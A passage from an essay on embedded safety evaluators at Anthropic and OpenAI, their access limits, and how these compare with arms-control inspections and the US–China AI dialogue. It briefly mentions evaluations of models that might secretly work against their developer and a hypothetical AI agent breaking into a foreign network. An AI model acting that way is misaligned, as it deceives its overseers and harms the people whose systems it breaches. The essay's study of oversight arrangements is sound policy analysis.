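| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to |
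| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by reward | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

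Anthropic and OpenAI both use versions of the protections from arms inspections. Anthropic separates the METR team from METR colleagues who work with it on other projects, Clubic reported. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object publicly without revealing what the company removed. Apollo may publish something it learned from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. INF inspectors and their escorts likewise both signed each measurement, but an inspector could record an unresolved suspicion without the host's consent.

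Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She also said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a recently fired OpenAI employee who had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, accused the company of quietly walking back the pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the evaluations, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

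The companies' fears were much like those of missile plant managers. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. According to CNA, one person told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. American monitors at Votkinsk had the same difficulty with missile canisters.

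Some evaluators also have financial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

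### Why a rival's inspector is a harder test

Visits by METR or Apollo can show whether outsiders can work inside an AI company without disrupting it, and whether they learn anything useful about safety. These visits show much less about whether the company could safely admit inspectors from a competing power.

A year without leaks from an evaluator such as METR would be weak evidence that foreign inspectors would not leak. A company can sue an evaluator that leaks for breach of contract, end the arrangement and choose someone else next time. A treaty inspector would probably have immunity from prosecution, and the host would have only limited grounds for rejecting him. METR also has no competing model to improve, while a Chinese inspector's government could pass an idea to developers with chips ready to test it.

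A rival government also needs stronger proof than an evaluator does. An evaluator can start by assuming that the company's records are genuine, and can rely on former colleagues, whistleblowers and the press to expose a serious lie. A rival government has to consider that the host may have created the records to deceive it. It would ask for raw data, surprise visits and the use of its own equipment, each of which would put the host's secrets at greater risk than anything in the METR arrangement.

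The access that companies refuse their evaluators is more informative. A developer that won't show METR its model architecture, or let Apollo read its Slack messages, is very unlikely to allow a Chinese official to see either. These refusals show roughly the minimum that hosts would want to keep from a rival. They may slightly overstate it, because evaluators publish their findings and a treaty inspector would normally report in confidence.

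### The US–China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have started to discuss AI risks but not inspections. After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry also described a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

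By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the two governments had launched the dialogue. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also said they were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. None of these accounts mentions a right to visit the other country's companies or data centres.

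Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to provide little more than notification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

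The logic of managed access could help states warn each other about AI incidents without exposing secrets. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese network, Chinese engineers would want to know how, and a full answer would reveal what the model can do. The notice could instead identify the affected systems and explain how to stop the intrusion, while leaving out how the developer built the model.

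Two governments could also exchange testing practices before any inspection. Each could give the other its tests, run the ones it received on its own country's models, and report the results. Neither would have to show the other its models, but each would have to trust the other's reports. If that trust broke down, a jointly designed computer that ran the tests and displayed only the scores might be a smaller step than admitting inspectors. Scher and colleagues likewise propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the rest of their treaty in stages.
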